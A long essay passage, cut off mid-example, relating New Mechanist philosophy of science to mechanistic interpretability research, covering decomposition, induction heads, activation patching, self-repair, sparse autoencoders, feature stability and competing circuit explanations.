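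Scientists need some way to tell whether they have left out relevant details. Tudor Baetu's *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* proposes using simulations. Roughly, if a mathematical model of the known parts reproduces the phenomenon, those parts are enough to account for it. The last row of the gas table shows how this test could fail. At 1,000 K the effects of size and attraction almost exactly cancel, and both equations give 82.1 atmospheres. A physicist who tested the ideal model only under those conditions might think it included everything relevant, although it omits two factors that each change the pressure by more than 3 atmospheres.

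The same issue arises for computer simulations of the brain. The Blue Brain project has simulated a column of the cortex in fine biological detail, while Chris Eliasmith's model Spaun is much less detailed but performs eight tasks. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that an explanatory model should include only causally relevant detail. By this standard, Blue Brain's extra detail would help explain one of Spaun's tasks only if it affected how a brain performs that task.

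### Clean parts and untidy systems

Many idealisations concern a mechanism's parts. Van der Waals treated each molecule as a hard ball with a definite edge. But a carbon dioxide molecule is an elongated cloud of electrons that thins out gradually, so it has no edge. A ball can still represent it because real molecules repel each other strongly once they get close, and balls of the right size keep about the same distance apart.

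The right size for the balls depends on the phenomenon. Van der Waals's b implies balls about 0.32 nanometres across, but matching the gas's viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) requires balls about 0.45 nanometres across. Neither figure is the molecule's true width. Using the larger balls in van der Waals's equation would raise the calculated pressure in the one-litre box from 22.1 to more than 24 atmospheres and undo most of his correction.

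Researchers are less sure where one part of the brain ends and the next begins. Krickel and colleagues discuss a 2017 study in which Meichen Yu and colleagues represented the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease as networks. Yu and colleagues used an atlas that divides the brain into 90 regions, and measured how closely the rhythms of each pair of regions were synchronised. In healthy people, some regions are hubs with unusually strong connections to the rest. These regions were the most disrupted in the patients, and patients whose hubs had weaker connections tended to do worse on cognitive tests. The study found only correlations, so the loss of hubs may not cause the cognitive decline.

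Craver has objected to some network models of the brain because their regions are more or less arbitrary and their links are statistical. Carlos Zednik replied that regions chosen for convenience can still approximate the working parts. A rough approximation may be enough for the finding about hubs, since moving a border by a few millimetres probably wouldn't turn a major hub into an ordinary region.

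A border that cuts through a working part is more misleading. Suppose that half of a group of cells lies in region A and half in region B. The activity recorded from A is S + X and the activity recorded from B is S + Y, where S comes from the shared group and X and Y come from the other cells in each region. If S, X and Y are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between A and B is 0.5. A researcher who treats the regions as separate parts will conclude that they communicate, when she has counted one part twice. She could catch the mistake by moving the border so that the whole group lay inside one region, because the correlation would then disappear.

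### Which causes, parts and levels?

Catching such mistakes requires some idea of what a good part is, and Franklin-Hall argues that New Mechanists have not supplied one. She compares four models of the same phenomenon, which is that a nerve cell releases chemical transmitters at one end when it receives them at the other:

- **The textbook model.** Transmitters open channels in the membrane, sodium enters, the change in voltage spreads along the cell, and calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.
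- **The vibration model.** Suppose that arriving transmitters also make the membrane vibrate slightly, with no further effects. This model goes from the transmitters to the vibration and then to the entry of calcium.
- **The quarter-neuron model.** The cell consists of four large chunks, and each one changes the state of the next until the last releases transmitters.
- **The atomic model.** The parts are atoms, and physical laws describe how they interact.

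All four models correctly link the input to the output, but only the textbook model seems to be a good explanation. Franklin-Hall asks what principle excludes the others.

Woodward's account of causation can exclude the vibration, because stopping the vibration alone would not stop the release. Franklin-Hall accepts this but points out that New Mechanists who rely on Woodward have added little of their own. Peter Machamer and Jim Bogen appealed to activities instead, but denied that activities have anything informative in common, so they could say only that scientists don't count the vibration as an activity that leads to the release. This part of her objection is mostly about who deserves the credit, and a New Mechanist can adopt Woodward's account.

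The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. According to Craver, scientists should be able to detect a real component in several independent ways and use it to change other things, and it should exist in normal cells and have stable properties. Quarter-neurons meet the first three criteria. The stability criterion is too easy to meet if a little stability is enough. If components must be as stable as possible, atoms meet it better than proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

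Franklin-Hall suggests a compromise on the New Mechanists' behalf, requiring a part's relevant properties to stay stable wherever the cell's behaviour does. The quarter-neurons meet this requirement too, because each can pass the signal on for as long as the cell works. They also pass Craver's mutual manipulability test. Altering a quarter changes what the cell releases, and exposing the cell to transmitters changes what each quarter does. Franklin-Hall objects that defining good parts as the ones scientists accept only reports what scientists do.

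Near-decomposability doesn't seem to be the missing principle. It gives a reason not to cut a muscle into cubes, but it doesn't seem to rule out cutting a neuron into quarters. Each quarter affects the next mainly through the voltage where they meet, and far more happens within each quarter than between quarters, so the division fits Simon's pattern fairly well.

To exclude the atomic model, many New Mechanists say that we should explain what a thing does by its immediate components, one level down. Franklin-Hall replies that nobody can identify the immediate components without first knowing what counts as a component. She also asks why we should stop one level down, since if dividing the cell into channels and membranes improves the explanation, dividing those into atoms should improve it further. Siegel and Craver still described the choice of level as an open question in 2023. Craver and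 Kaplan's contrasts help here, because most facts about individual atoms make no difference to whether the cell releases transmitters. But Krickel and Kohár's procedure starts by finding the mechanism's parts, so we can't use it to decide how to divide the cell.

### Different divisions for different purposes

A pluralist can reply that the cell has no single best division, because different purposes call for different parts. Dividing a neuron into quarters is a coarse version of a method neuroscientists use, though four segments would usually be too few. To study how a signal spreads through a branching neuron, they often divide the cell into short segments, treat the voltage within each segment as uniform, and calculate the current between neighbours. This explains why a signal that arrives far out on a branch is weaker by the time it reaches the cell body, but not how the membrane lets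 the current through. To explain that, they need to include the channels as parts.

The pluralist still has to say what makes a division good for a purpose. One answer is that a good division lets us predict the effects of the changes we care about. The textbook model lets us predict that a drug that blocks sodium channels will stop the signal, while a model with only four chunks and their states doesn't. This answers Franklin-Hall's challenge about quarter-neurons but not the one about atoms, since a complete atomic model would in principle allow every such prediction. To resist that model, a pluralist has to add that a good explanation also shows which differences don't matter, as the derivation of Boyle's law does. Anyone who looks for the one correct decomposition of an artificial neural network also has to say what it would be correct for.

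Whether a division is acceptable depends on the system as well as on the purpose. To explain pressure, physicists divide air into molecules, but to explain sound they usually divide it into small parcels that each have a pressure and a density. Molecules constantly cross from one parcel to the next. Near the ground this hardly matters, because a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so a parcel can be far smaller than a sound wave and still act as a unit. At a height of 120 kilometres, a molecule travels a few metres between collisions. A parcel small enough to describe a sound wave one metre long would lose its molecules before they collided with each other, so physicists would have to explain what happens to the wave in terms of molecules.

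## Applying the minimal definition to neural networks

Engineers choose an artificial neural network's overall layout, but training sets the numbers that determine what the network does. As a result, engineers usually can't say how the trained network performs a task. Researchers in **mechanistic interpretability** try to explain the network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions, so they are looking for roughly what Glennan defines as a mechanism.

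A network calculates its output from its input in a series of layers. Its **weights** are numbers that determine how strongly one unit (or artificial neuron) affects another, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its **activations** are the values its units take for a particular input. A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, and it keeps a list of activations for every token in the text. An **attention head** moves information between these lists by calculating how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copying information from the most relevant. A **feature** is a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, that the network represents, often as a pattern across many units. A **circuit** is a group of connected components that together do an identifiable job.

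### The induction head

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that builds language models, published a study of a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If a text reads "the cat sat on the mat, the cat", the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "sat". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe how two attention heads in successive layers do this:

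1. The *previous-token head*, in the earlier layer, records at each position which token came just before. At "sat", it records "cat".
2. The *induction head*, in the later layer, compares the current token (the second "cat") with these records. The record at "sat" matches, so the head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability.

Some made-up numbers show how the two heads depend on each other. Suppose the induction head gives a score of 5 to any position whose record matches and 0 to the rest. It converts scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Only "sat" matches among the eight words, so it gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 7), or about 95.5% of the attention. If a researcher ablates the previous-token head, so that it records nothing, no position matches and each gets 12.5%. The word "the" occurs three times, so it gets 37.5% in all, and the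 model no longer favours "sat". If she instead moves the record "cat" from "sat" to "on", the induction head will attend mostly to "on".

The circuit fits each clause of the minimal definition:

| Clause | Induction circuit |
|---|---|
| A phenomenon | The model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| Parts | The two heads and the records at each position |
| Activities and interactions | One head writes the records, and the other compares them with the current token and copies what it finds |
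| Organisation | The writing head comes in an earlier layer, and it writes where the other head reads |
| Responsibility | Removing either head, or altering the records, changes what the model predicts |

Organisation matters here as much as in a clock. If the heads changed places, the induction head would run before there were any records to compare. The circuit also meets most of the conditions that Glennan left out. For example, it works regularly, because the same text always produces the same activations. Whether it meets the function condition is less clear. No engineer planned the circuit, but training presumably kept it because it improved the model's predictions.

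Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it. Their evidence was strongest for small models. Later work has found induction heads inside larger circuits, including one that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that circuit helps the model answer "Mary". But in 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that learning from a few worked examples depended mainly on a different kind of head, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had started as induction heads earlier in training. The induction circuit therefore remains a good explanation of how models repeat sequences, but it explains less of in-context learning than Olsson and colleagues suggested.

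The previous-token head uses the same procedure whatever the token is, so Millière and Buckner argue that the place where it writes works much like a variable in a computer program, which can hold any value. They point out that the circuit stores a value in one step and uses it in another, which critics have long doubted neural networks can do.

### How philosophers have used New Mechanism

Philosophers who connect interpretability with New Mechanism have mostly relied on founders other than Glennan. Drawing on Bechtel and Craver, Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism, using decomposition and localisation and then putting the system back together.

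The main example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues first generated images that strongly activated particular units, and used these images to sort units in the first five layers into families. They then traced the connections backwards from the units that responded to curves. Early units that detect simple edges feed into units that detect lines, and these feed into the curve detectors. To check that the detectors weren't only responding to certain curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves, and the detectors responded regardless of colour or fill. Finally, they set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same plan, and it responded to curves in much the same way as the original.

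The last step is particularly good evidence, because a wrong account of how the parts work together would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. It doesn't prove that the original network works in exactly the same way, since different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

Millière and Buckner take their account of mechanisms from Machamer and colleagues, Craver and Woodward. Woodward's interventions matter most to them, because a network can contain information without using it. They compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word. To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to intervene by changing something inside it. In *activation patching*, they might run a model on "The capital of France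 is" and save its activations, then run it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), cites Glennan but doesn't use the minimal definition in his argument. He quotes Glennan's 1996 definition, with its "direct causal laws", as one example of how philosophers define mechanisms. He also takes from Glennan's 2017 book the points that diagrams can represent mechanisms and that a mechanistic explanation resembles a causal story. When he describes an image network, he relies more on Machamer and colleagues, identifying the network's starting and finishing conditions and its regular operation.

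Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the closest use of the minimal definition, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They take their definition of a mechanism from the 2022 article by Glennan and his co-authors, and use it to argue against contrasting "mechanistic" research with research on behaviour. Since every mechanism is for some phenomenon, researchers have to establish what a network does before they can explain it. Carefully testing where a network makes mistakes can also rule out some hypotheses about how it works inside. For instance, a model that could repeat only sequences from its training data would fail on sequences of random words, but a model using an induction head would not.

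### Is a network a mechanism at all?

Rabiza considers an objection that would undermine all of these proposals. A strict view of mechanistic explanation requires us to describe the physical parts that produce the phenomenon. But a network is usually a mathematical specification. No chip contains a separate physical object for each unit, and the computer just multiplies large tables of numbers.

He gives two replies. The first is that an explanation in terms of units and circuits is a *mechanism sketch*, which leaves out physical details on purpose. The sketch still constrains the hardware, because any machine that runs the network must hold the right values and change them in the right order. The second reply is that a network is a *functional* mechanism, whose purpose is to compute. Philosophers already describe a Turing machine as having organised parts that explain what it computes, even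 if nobody has built it.

The second reply is partly unnecessary under the minimal definition, which doesn't require a mechanism to have a purpose, so it doesn't matter whether computing is really what networks are for. The reply is also insufficient, because Glennan held that a mechanism exists at a particular place and time, and a mathematical function doesn't. On his view, the mechanism has to be a computer running the network, and a file of weights on a disk, like the engine on a shelf, isn't yet a mechanism for anything.

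This seems to answer the objection. While the computer runs, each activation is a pattern of electrical states in its memory, and changing that pattern changes the output. The pattern may be spread over several chips and may move, but New Mechanists already allow parts to be spread throughout a system. A physicist could also explain the computer's behaviour in terms of its transistors, which would explain better why it overheats but less well why it predicts "sat".

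### Modularity at the level of single units

Kästner and Crook expect networks to be easier to understand than brains, partly because researchers know every weight and can carry out any experiment they can think of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also note that researchers can intervene on a network at any point and as precisely as they like. This has a consequence for modularity, which a network with two units and one output can illustrate:

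- h₁ = 2x, or 0 if that is negative
- h₂ = x − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- y = h₁ + 3h₂

If the input x is 2, the units have activations of 4 and 1, and the output is 7. If a researcher then overwrites h₁ with 0, the second unit still has an activation of 1, and the output is 3, as the unchanged equations predict. She could do the same to any unit in a network of any size by adding an instruction that replaces the calculated number with another. So every network of this kind is modular, in Hausman and Woodward's sense, at the level of single units.

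This kind of modularity is trivial. A network with random weights has it to the same degree as one that writes fluent English, so it isn't evidence that training has produced anything a person could understand. But it does give researchers an advantage over biologists. The cells in the finches' brains apparently adjusted after losing some of their input, whereas the units in a network with fixed weights can't change how they respond. If later units make up for an ablated one, they do so by the same equations as before. Modularity could fail over a longer period if someone resumed training after the ablation, because the remaining weights would change.

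Woodward's 2002 condition concerns changes to the equations themselves, and networks meet it less easily. InceptionV1 uses the same weights for many units so that it can detect a curve anywhere in a picture. Adjusting a shared weight changes the equations for all the units that use it, just as trimming the metal strip in the box of amplifiers changed several gains. The previous-token head also uses one set of weights at every position in a text. But a programmer can give any unit its own copy of the weights and alter only that copy, so the condition still holds in principle.

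Modularity comes into question when we look for larger parts. Millière and Buckner explain that networks can represent more features than they have units, with some interference between them. Suppose a network represents three features with two units. We can draw the two activations as a point on a flat sheet and the three features as arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart. The strength of each feature is how far the point lies along its arrow. Moving the point a distance of 1 along the first arrow strengthens the first feature by 1 and weakens each of the others by 0.5. The three strengths always add up to zero, so nobody can change one while holding the other two fixed, although the two units can take any values.

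The interference might not matter much in practice, for example if the features rarely occur together and later units ignore negative strengths. But this depends on the network. Single units can always change separately, but it is an open question whether a trained network also has larger parts that mean something to us and can change separately.

### The charge of reductionism

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as "reductionist". The usual worry about reductionism is that someone can know everything about a system's smallest pieces and still not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend the field, call neural networks an exemplar of reductionism's pitfalls, because we know every weight but don't know how the network as a whole works.

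Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic approach need not treat lower levels as more important or more real than higher ones. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity when explaining a reflex, and then explain the firing itself by ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic. The explanation of the induction head supports this reply, since it involves two heads and the records that pass between them but no individual weights.

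However, the reply only shows that mechanistic explanation doesn't have to be reductionist. A critic could accept this and still doubt that researchers who start with small components will ever explain the behaviour of a large model. Rabiza acknowledges that they were still far from doing so. The curve circuit covers the first five layers of a 22-layer network. In another of his examples, researchers at Anthropic divided the activity of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, but the model had one layer, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Kästner and Crook answer that nobody needs to examine every weight, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and a fairly abstract description is often enough.

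Rabiza also concedes that complex networks may resemble non-decomposable systems. If so, he suggests, researchers could explain them by their overall pattern of connections. On the minimal definition, such a network would still have a mechanism, because its units would be responsible for what it does, though it might be impossible to describe that mechanism in a reasonable number of words.

### Is there one true decomposition?

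Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if a network has meaningful larger parts, there is a single underlying explanation for researchers to find. They call it the *ur-explanation*, meaning the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step. Matching the network's final answers isn't enough, because a different procedure could give the same answers.

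They base their case on a well-known argument about science. Physicists' theories make successful predictions about things nobody had yet observed, and this would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice:

1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond to anything in the world, so the structures are real and there is something to explain.
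2. Suppose that a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, including what happens when someone intervenes. This would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique. Their argument gives some support to the first claim but very little to the second. A successful prediction is a reason to think that a description is roughly true, but a system can have more than one true description. For example, two units with activations of 3 and 4 can be described as 3 along one axis and 4 along another, or as 5 along a single direction between the axes. Both descriptions give the same activations, so we can't use the activations to tell which description belongs to the ur-explanation. A complete record of the network's calculations would also match the activations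 perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that such a record always exists, but deny that it is a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They see this assumption in much of the technical literature, where researchers write of finding a network's "true" features or of carving it at its joints. Some methods for finding features produce a few broad ones or many narrow ones, depending on a setting the researcher chooses. People who expect one correct list see this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues suggest that each list may be useful for a different purpose, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception.

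Williams and colleagues argue against one true decomposition partly on the grounds that mechanisms have many levels, but many levels don't rule one out. A body divides into organs, organs into cells and cells into molecules, and someone could hold that there is exactly one correct division at each level. Similarly, if a broad feature for legal language divided neatly into narrower ones for contracts and court rulings, the broad and narrow features could belong to a single hierarchy. Williams and colleagues need divisions that cut across each other, as parcels of air cut across the paths of air molecules. They do appeal to such cases when they endorse the view that science often needs several cross-cutting models.

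The two positions are closer than they first appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the *best* explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who only wants to steer a model can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote a saying by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that all these explanations have the same target. Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and don't think it also needs a unique target.

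Glennan's view doesn't settle which is right. He thought that mechanisms exist whether or not anyone describes them, which fits the idea of a target. But a mechanism is always for a phenomenon, so a network that both translates and does arithmetic has at least two, and the minimal definition doesn't specify how to divide either of them into parts. Pluralists can accept different descriptions for different purposes, but they still have to reject some decompositions, because contradictory explanations can't both be true. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two contradictory published explanations of how the same model performs a mathematical task.

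### Ranking decompositions by description length

When several explanations fit a network equally well, researchers need some other way to choose. *Evaluating Explanations* lists properties that count in an explanation's favour, including simplicity, success with new data and the ability to connect separate observations. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a group that includes Ayonrinde, turn simplicity into a measurement. They propose that, among the decompositions that are faithful enough, we should prefer the one with the shortest description. The total length, in bits, has two parts:

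- **The representation cost** is the length of a description of the components and of how they connect. It doesn't depend on who reads it.
- **The interpretation cost** is the length of the further explanation that a reader needs to understand the components. It depends on what the reader already knows.

A calculation shows why this measure favours decomposable systems. Suppose one layer of a network connects 100 inputs to 100 outputs, with a weight for each pair. Describing its 10,000 weights at 8 bits each takes 80,000 bits. Now suppose the layer divides into ten groups, each with ten inputs and ten outputs, and has no connections between groups. Each group has 100 weights, so the weights take 8,000 bits in all. Recording which group each input and output belongs to takes about 660 more, for a total almost 90% shorter than the first description.

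These groups are the blocks in Simon's matrix. If the connections between them were weak instead of absent, leaving them out would introduce an error. Gauderis and colleagues let the user set how much error is acceptable, so a nearly decomposable layer would get the shorter description under a loose standard but not under a strict one. Dividing a system further doesn't always help, because each division adds connections to describe. In the example, splitting each group into single units would only make the list of labels longer.

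A shorter description can also be harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues accept a new decomposition only if it saves at least as many bits in representing the network as it adds in interpreting it. Dividing the layer saves about 71,000 bits. If a reader needed 75,000 bits of extra explanation to understand the ten parts, the undivided layer would be better for her. A reader who already had names for what the parts did should prefer the division.

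The proposal therefore partly supports both sides of the dispute. Once we fix a reader, an acceptable error and a way of encoding descriptions, there may well be a single best decomposition. But the network doesn't determine any of these choices, so the best decomposition can change when they do, as Williams and colleagues would expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that simplicity is also a sign of truth, and *Evaluating Explanations* treats it that way. This reply seems more plausible when one description is far shorter than its rivals under every reasonable encoding than when their ranking depends on the encoding.

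Researchers can't easily measure the interpretation cost, so they shorten the representation instead and hope the result is easier to understand. Some methods for dividing up a network's weights already do this. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the strategy is safe if the encoding gives shorter descriptions to the components that people find easier to interpret. But designing such an encoding requires knowing in advance which components those are.

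## How far trained neural networks decompose

Removing, or ablating, one component of a trained network can mislead researchers about what it does, because later components often change their output and partly make up for the loss. This effect is called self-repair.

### Self-repair

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda looked for this effect in several language models. In one experiment, they ran Pythia-160M, a model with about 160 million weights, on ordinary text and ablated an attention head just before the last layer of neurons. They did this by replacing the head's output with its output on other text, then measured how much each neuron in the last layer compensated. The neuron that compensated most had usually been cancelling part of the head's contribution to the prediction, and it cancelled less after the ablation.

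For example, suppose the head adds 4 to the score of the correct next word, the neuron adds −0.5 times whatever the head adds, and the rest of the network adds 3. The score is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5. Without the head, the neuron adds nothing and the score is 3. A researcher who judged the head by this drop would think it adds 2, half of what it actually adds.

Self-repair of this kind is compatible with causal modularity because the neuron's output changes but still equals −0.5 times the head's contribution. In a gene network that reorganises after a knockout, the corresponding coefficient would change, so the original equations would no longer predict the result. A researcher can also prevent the compensation in a neural network by ablating the head while holding the neuron at its earlier value of −2. The score then falls to 1, a drop equal to the head's full contribution of 4.

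Self-repair makes a network harder to study one part at a time. Removing the neuron alone would raise the score from 5 to 7, and removing the head alone would lower it to 3. These two effects add up to zero, but removing both parts would lower the score to 3.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between texts. Hu and colleagues compare self-repair to the recovery of song in zebra finches after permanent damage to Nif. The comparison is fair insofar as the effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the system responds, although the rules governing the finches' cells, unlike those governing these neurons, probably changed. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation a component performs and then predict which later quantities will change. In the example, someone who thinks the neuron cancels half of the head's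 contribution should predict that doubling this contribution to 8 will raise the score to 7.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads and neurons are parts that engineers chose, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for better parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes the first network's activations as sums of features, few of which are active at once. It works in two steps:

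1. It takes the activations at one position in the text (768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2) and calculates how active each of its own features is. Most of them get a value of zero.
2. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the sum close to the original activations while keeping few features active. In the usual version, it minimises

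(squared error of the sum) + λ × (a penalty for active features),

where a larger λ means fewer active features and a larger error. Another version simply keeps the most active features, such as the top 64, and sets the rest to zero. The full set of features, called the dictionary, can be much larger than the number of activations.

An autoencoder that keeps 64 features per token will find 64 in any network, even one with random weights, so the small number of active features is not evidence that the network uses its parts selectively. A better sign is how much of the original activations those few features reproduce.

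Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. One difficulty is *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text. Feature splitting alone doesn't rule out one true decomposition, since the features could form a single hierarchy.

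*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, can describe it with only one. The penalty for active features therefore favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information and are less basic than the six.

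Leask and colleagues asked whether real dictionaries are complete and whether their features are basic. To test completeness, they used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reproduced the activations better. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reproduction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 such features when compared with the 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Features with a close match tended to make the reproduction worse, because the autoencoder then counted the same information twice.

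Leask and colleagues tested whether features are basic by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. This autoencoder had 2,304 features of its own and described each direction with about four of them. It described the direction for Albert Einstein with features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only such descriptions picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

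These descriptions accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the remainder could be specific to Einstein. Writing a direction as a sum also doesn't show that the network builds it from those pieces. To test that, a researcher would have to change the "German" part and see whether the model's treatment of Einstein changed as she expected. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic features exists. They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to reveal one, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

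### Features that change between training runs

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and kept the 64 most active. They received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random numbers they started from.

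Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as a match if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. This standard is fairly demanding because two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
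|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| How often a feature is active, on average | 0.44% of tokens | 0.18% of tokens |
| Automatic explanations that mention a substring | 11% | 39% |
| Effective number of dimensions, out of 768 | About 620 | About 450 to 500 |

The unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features, with four times as many unstable ones because those are rarely active. Removing the stable features still harmed the reproduced activations and GPT-2's predictions much more. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. Instability also depends partly on the method. An older kind of autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of capping the number of active features, had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced only 83% of the variance in the activations,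 compared with 89% for the capped kind.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the *subspace* they occupied did. A subspace contains every direction you can make by combining some given directions, as a flat sheet contains every direction you can make from two arrows drawn on it. Two autoencoders can learn different features that occupy the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could produce unstable features by generating artificial activations from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The explanation probably fits some of GPT-2's unstable features, but they don't claim that it fits all of them. Those features occupy a region with hundreds of dimensions,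 whereas a plane has two.

This result is mixed evidence on whether a network has one true decomposition. Roughly half the features recur almost every time, which would be surprising if they were only artefacts of the method. In the unstable region, the activations seem to determine the subspace but not how to divide it.

In a further experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, yet automatic explanations of them could still score highly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares results like this to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of analysis made so many comparisons that, by chance, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A plausible explanation of a feature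 is therefore weak evidence that the feature is a working part of the network.

### Many explanations of one small network

Autoencoders might disagree because they are imperfect tools. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Logic gates can do this in more than one way:

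- Check that at least one input is 1, check that they are not both 1, and combine the answers with AND.
- Check for "B but not A", check for "A but not B", and combine the answers with OR.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that give the right answer on their own. They then interpreted the neurons in a circuit as logic gates, and found 25 interpretations that fitted their activations exactly.

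They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing those neurons affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding steps would affect the algorithm's output. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

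One reason for such results is that an activation can contain more than one yes-or-no distinction. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and a neuron's activation is A + B. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "yes" will read the neuron as an OR gate, while one who counts only values above 1.5 will read it as an AND gate.

Some of the 85 circuits may be compatible, since one could contain another plus some unnecessary neurons. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps can't both be *the* algorithm the network uses, so the usual tests are too weak to identify it. The result shows that a system can divide into working parts in several ways that all pass the same tests. It doesn't show how often this happens in language models, whose far more varied inputs could rule out more candidates.

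Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter components outside a model's known circuit to make variants that should work in the same way. They check whether the variants' activations resemble the original model's more than another model's do. They tried this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which GPT-2 and Pythia models complete using different circuits, according to earlier studies. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model tested, with 2.8 billion weights, matched one with 160 million. A mechanism can therefore recur in networks of very different sizes, even if researchers can't agree on a unique description of it.

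### Dividing the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's weights, whereas autoencoders divide its activations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each matrix, or table, of weights into a sum of *rank-one* pieces. Each piece measures how far the input lies along one direction and outputs a fixed vector scaled by that amount.

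Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns an input (a, b) into (3a + b, a + 3b). We can write it as the sum of two rank-one pieces:

- P turns (a, b) into (2a + 2b, 2a + 2b), so it responds to the sum of the inputs.
- Q turns (a, b) into (a − b, b − a), so it responds to the difference between them.

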